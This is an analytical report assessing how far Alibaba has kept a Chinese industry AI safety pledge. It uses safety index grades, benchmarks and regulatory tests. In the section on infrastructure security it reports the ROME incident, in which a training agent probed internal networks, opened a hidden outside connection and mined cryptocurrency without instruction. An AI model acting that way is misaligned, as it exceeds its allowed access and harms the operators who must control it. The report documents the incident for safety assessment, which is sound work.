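The May guidelines came from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. They call for people to keep control over AI applications and be able to intervene at key stages, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing that Alibaba helped to found. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the drafters, so Alibaba had a say in the advice, but helping to draft it is not a promise to follow it.

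The July pact on personal data is narrower and easier to attribute. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) lists Alibaba among the 31 initial signatories. The pact covers how agents collect, process and use personal data, so it is closest to clause 3 of the AIIA pledge. It does not address the risk that an agent might escape human control or help an attacker.

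The Shanghai conference that month produced proposals for governments. MLex (2026) reported that China's internet regulator proposed international cooperation on agents, including common technical standards and safety management throughout an agent's life. A day earlier, on 16 July, 29 countries had signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had first proposed the organization at the 2025 conference where Yu released the Framework. Neither initiative adds to Alibaba's commitments.

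CAICT and 19 other founding organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a self-discipline convention on AI agents on 4 November at the World Internet Conference's summit in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that the founding companies promised to take the lead in carrying it out. Four of its eight measures concern trust, security, internal governance and user protection. The other four concern connecting agents to one another, making them compatible, spreading them through industry and widening access. Alibaba could therefore carry out much of the convention by making its agents work with other companies' products, while doing comparatively little to make them safer.

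## What Alibaba has done under each clause

No outsider appears to have audited Alibaba against the pledge. The closest thing to an audit is the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades large AI developers, mostly on public evidence. The index covers subjects outside the pledge, and the institute can see little of the data and infrastructure work that the pledge covers, so the index's underlying evidence is more useful here than its grades.

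The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 edition covers 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains closest to their expertise and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades. Alibaba Cloud came sixth of nine companies with a D-, or 0.87 on a scale that runs up to 4.3. Anthropic came first with only a C+. In the previous edition, from December 2025, Alibaba Cloud came last of eight.

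| Domain | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | F |
| Current harms | D+ | C- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |
| Overall | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |

Little can be inferred from the changes, because the panel lost two members and gained one, and the institute added two indicators on current harms. Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey for either edition, so the graders had no private information from the company.

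### Teams, baselines and open models

The evidence for Alibaba is strongest on the first half of clause 1, a commitment to have a leader and specialised teams. In November 2025 the company published an "AI for Good" report with a preface by its chief technology officer, Wu Zeming. He also chaired the technology ethics governance committee that the group set up in 2022, according to the Chinese news site 环球网's account of the report's launch, *阿里巴巴发布AI向善行动报告 AI向善是技术走向成熟的试炼场* (2025). By 31 March 2025 several units had their own ethics arrangements, including Tongyi Lab, which built Qwen at the time, and DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute.

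The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with a two-layer safety strategy, with one layer run by a team working on the Qwen models and the other by the group's security team. This fits what Qian Lei described in December 2024. The reviewers raised Alibaba's grade for safety frameworks slightly because it had dedicated teams.

It is less clear whether an ethics committee counts as the leader responsible for AI safety that the pledge calls for. The report's six principles include safety, reliability and controllability, but most of the examples at the launch were useful applications of AI. A developer had used a Qwen model to build cheap smart glasses for blind people, and a DAMO Academy system had screened more than 90,000 CT scans at a hospital in Jiaxing and found 27 pancreatic cancers. These examples don't show who at Alibaba could stop the release of a dangerous model, and the reorganisations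 of 2026 make that harder to work out.

There is much less evidence of a risk baseline. Alibaba has not published a safety framework, and the nearest public equivalent is the compliance points that CAICT described. The pledge earned Alibaba some credit from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who gave companies without a framework slightly higher grades if they had signed safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The institute may have been too generous, because it credits Alibaba in its evidence sheets with signing the July 2025 revision, which the company does not appear to have done.

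The institute found that Alibaba had released open weights from the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series without tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections that are hard to remove by further training. It found the same for the open models it checked from Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Mistral. Alibaba is no worse than these competitors on this point, but that is a weak defence for a company that promised "appropriate" measures.

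### Testing before release

Alibaba says it assesses its models on each category of risk before launch. It may well do so, but outsiders can check little of this from its public documents. The institute found no mention of tests of Qwen 3.5 Max, then Alibaba's flagship, in any of five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming against developers, and manipulation. It also found no sign of outside testing before release, and no public bounty programme for flaws in the model's behaviour.

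This explains the F for risk assessment. DeepSeek and Mistral had disclosed equally little, and none of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Alibaba may still have complied with clause 2, which requires red-teaming but not publication. Evidence collection for the index also ended five months before Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, its current flagship, so the index doesn't cover what the company did for that model.

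Alibaba does surprisingly well on safety tests that outsiders can run on its models. On HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination and similar harms, a preview of Qwen3.6-Max scored 0.98 out of 1. This was the highest score in the index, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.97 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.96. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies, the Qwen model appropriately refused 86% of requests, level with Claude but behind GPT-5.5 at 93%. Such results are unlikely without serious safety training, and are indirect evidence that Alibaba tests for ordinary harmful content.

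Qwen did poorly, however, on a test of dangerous expertise. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, asks models expert-level virology questions that specialists have marked for refusal because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. Lower scores are better, and Qwen scored 99.5 out of 100, which implies that it answered almost all of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 99.5, DeepSeek's model scored 100, and Claude scored 42.3.

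A model can therefore be very good at refusing crude requests and still help with the kind of problem that frontier red-teaming is meant to find. If Alibaba tested for this weakness, it either released the model knowing about it or used a test that missed it.

CAICT has run its own safety tests on Qwen. In July 2025 it published results for 15 open coding models: nine from Qwen, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI. CAICT did not say which model received which rating.

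Only four models rated better than medium risk, so even if all four were Qwen models, at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. The two high-risk models may both have been other companies'. These results are the closest thing to an official Chinese assessment of Qwen, and they are unfavourable. CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results.

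### Data and infrastructure

Outsiders can check only one of the promises in clause 3 with any confidence, the one about models leaking private information. The Qwen preview scored 0.59 on the privacy part of TrustLLM, an academic benchmark. It tied with Zhipu's model and trailed only GPT-5.5 and Claude among the eight models tested. This is a respectable result, but a benchmark cannot show whether Alibaba encrypts its logs or who can read them.

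Under its privacy terms, Alibaba trains on what users type after removing identifying details, and the Future of Life Institute found that users cannot opt out. Every company in the institute's index trains on at least some users' data by default, but Anthropic, for example, lets users turn this off. Alibaba's practice does not break clause 3, which requires companies to secure data but doesn't limit how much they may use, though it does give Alibaba more private data to protect.

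The most informative evidence on clause 4 is an incident that occurred while Alibaba researchers were training ROME, an AI agent with 30 billion parameters. The agent began probing internal networks without being told to. It also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of security violations, and the suspicious traffic coincided with particular training episodes. The researchers described the incident in their paper on the system.

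The monitoring Alibaba promised in clause 4 worked in this episode. But the research team had not noticed the behaviour, and the training environment gave an experimental agent enough freedom to reach the outside world. The index's reviewers thought that Alibaba had "properly addressed" the problem. This is a single incident that Alibaba chose to publish, so it is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen.

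The index also lists emergency measures beside this incident, including tested rollbacks of deployed models, a live drill and a 24-hour duty roster. This list is not evidence of what Alibaba has done, because it cites the company survey, which Alibaba did not answer. The measures are probably those of Zhipu AI, which did answer and which the reviewers praised for its preparations for incidents.

There is no comparable evidence on penetration tests or on protection of the flagship model's weights. The institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in securing weights because they rarely disclose it.

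### Transparency

The ROME paper is also Alibaba's best evidence on clause 5. The reviewers praised the company for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Alibaba deserves credit for this, since it could easily have kept the embarrassing story private.

Alibaba's routine disclosure is weaker. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still advising it to publish basic evaluations and system cards, which describe a model's tests, limits and risks. By the following summer Alibaba had published neither the standing instructions it gives its chatbot nor a specification of how its models should behave. Most of the nine companies had published neither, and the pledge does not require them. But Alibaba has also published no test for severe misuse, which is an obvious gap in the clear information on limitations and risks that the pledge calls for.

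### Research

The ROME paper also fits clause 6 well, since an agent that mines cryptocurrency without being told to is a clear example of an "uncontrollable element."

In September 2025 the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One version reads a whole prompt or answer and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. The controversial label lets each operator decide how strict to be. Another version judges an answer as the chatbot writes it, so an operator can cut the answer off partway. The models come in three sizes and cover 119 languages and dialects. The team reported state-of-the-art results on English, Chinese and multilingual tests.

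This is also Alibaba's best step toward keeping its promise on open-source projects in clause 1, because it gives developers who build on Qwen a free filter. The filter could help well-meaning developers, but someone who downloads Qwen to do harm can leave it out.

The other work, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, is a January 2025 paper by three Alibaba researchers on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers often study this problem by having a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large model for the advanced AI. In Alibaba's version, copies of the large model argue for opposing answers, and the small model learns to label examples using those arguments. The large model then trains on those labels. The researchers found that debate helped the small model get reliable information from an untrustworthy large model, and that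 combining several small models improved the supervision further. They tested this on standard language tasks, which differ greatly from supervising a system that is trying to deceive people.

Given the paper, the F for existential safety looks a little harsh if it means that Alibaba has done nothing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found little evidence of engagement, or little credible strategy, at Alibaba and several other companies. They seem right about strategy, since a few good papers are not a plan, and nothing public connects this one to how Alibaba trains or releases Qwen.

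### Did the pledge change anything?

Much of this record began before the signing or would have existed without it. Alibaba set up its ethics committee two years earlier. The debate paper appeared within a month of the signing, so its authors must have done most of the work beforehand. The date given for the units' ethics arrangements, 31 March 2025, is the end of Alibaba's financial year and probably just the company's reporting date, so the arrangements may predate the signing. Chinese law also requires a good deal of content testing as part of registration, and requires companies to label AI-generated material.

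The institute's reviewers went further, saying they thought Alibaba's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than its own leadership. One called deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. On this view, Alibaba treats safety mainly as compliance. CAICT may not be pushing very hard for more, judging by a remark from one of its engineers, Song Ping. 环球网 reported that, at the launch of the AI for Good report, Song argued that the first step was to get AI used more widely, after which people could better discuss how to use it for good.

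One reply is that the law leaves important gaps the pledge could fill. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks. A Shenzhen rule requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but it does not apply to Qwen, which Alibaba develops in another province. According to ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan has likewise said that China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reporting to the government. A promise to red-team before every release could therefore add substantially to what the law requires.

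There is public evidence of Alibaba's actions mainly on the clauses that existing law already covered, and little on those where the pledge would have made a difference.

Qwen3Guard and the ROME disclosure are the best candidates for effects of the pledge, since both came after the signing and the law does not seem to have required either. But Alibaba could have done both without the pledge, since a cloud company has commercial reasons to offer customers a safety filter and researchers like to publish surprising results. The pledge may still have given safety staff inside Alibaba more influence, which outsiders would not see.

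### Is a foreign index a fair test?

A defender of Alibaba could argue, with some justification, that the index marks it down for failing to behave like an American company. The indicators include whistleblowing policies, the European Union's code of practice and a statement calling for superintelligence development to be banned for now, none of which the AIIA pledge mentions. Reviewers cited Alibaba's retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, which is serious but has little to do with the six clauses. An index that relies on public documents also favours companies that publish a lot of them, particularly in English.

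The institute has tried to correct for this. Its evidence sheets summarise the relevant Chinese rules, and the panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In December 2025 the reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, and the institute credited Alibaba with helping to write national standards on watermarking. Zhipu AI, which is also Chinese, answered the 2026 survey, so Alibaba's nationality did not prevent it from answering.

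Language also cannot explain the test results. Alibaba did very well on some Western benchmarks and badly on others. CAICT, which has no reason to favour English-language publications, rated most of the Qwen coding models it tested as medium risk or worse. The overall D- is a poor measure of whether Alibaba kept the pledge, but a Chinese assessor would still find most of the specific gaps behind it.

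### The evidence by clause

The last column rates the strength of the public evidence that Alibaba has acted on each clause, whether or not the pledge was the reason.

| Clause | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Teams, baselines and open-source measures | Ethics committee under a named executive; safety teams for Qwen and the group; Qwen3Guard. No published framework, and open weights lack tamper-resistant safeguards | Good on teams, weak on baselines, mixed on open models |
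| 2. Red-teaming before release | Alibaba's own account of its tests; high scores on ordinary harmful content. No published tests for severe risks; almost no refusals on hazardous virology | Moderate for content, very weak for frontier risks |
| 3. Data security | Respectable privacy score. No opt-out from training on user content; poisoning defences and encryption not open to checking | Weak |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Firewall caught the ROME agent, though the research team had missed it. No public evidence on penetration tests or protection of weights | Moderate, but from one incident |
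| 5. Transparency | Candid account of the ROME incident. Little published on severe risks; no answer to either survey | Weak to moderate |
| 6. Frontier research | ROME paper, Qwen3Guard and the debate paper, all public | Good, though with no visible link to release decisions |
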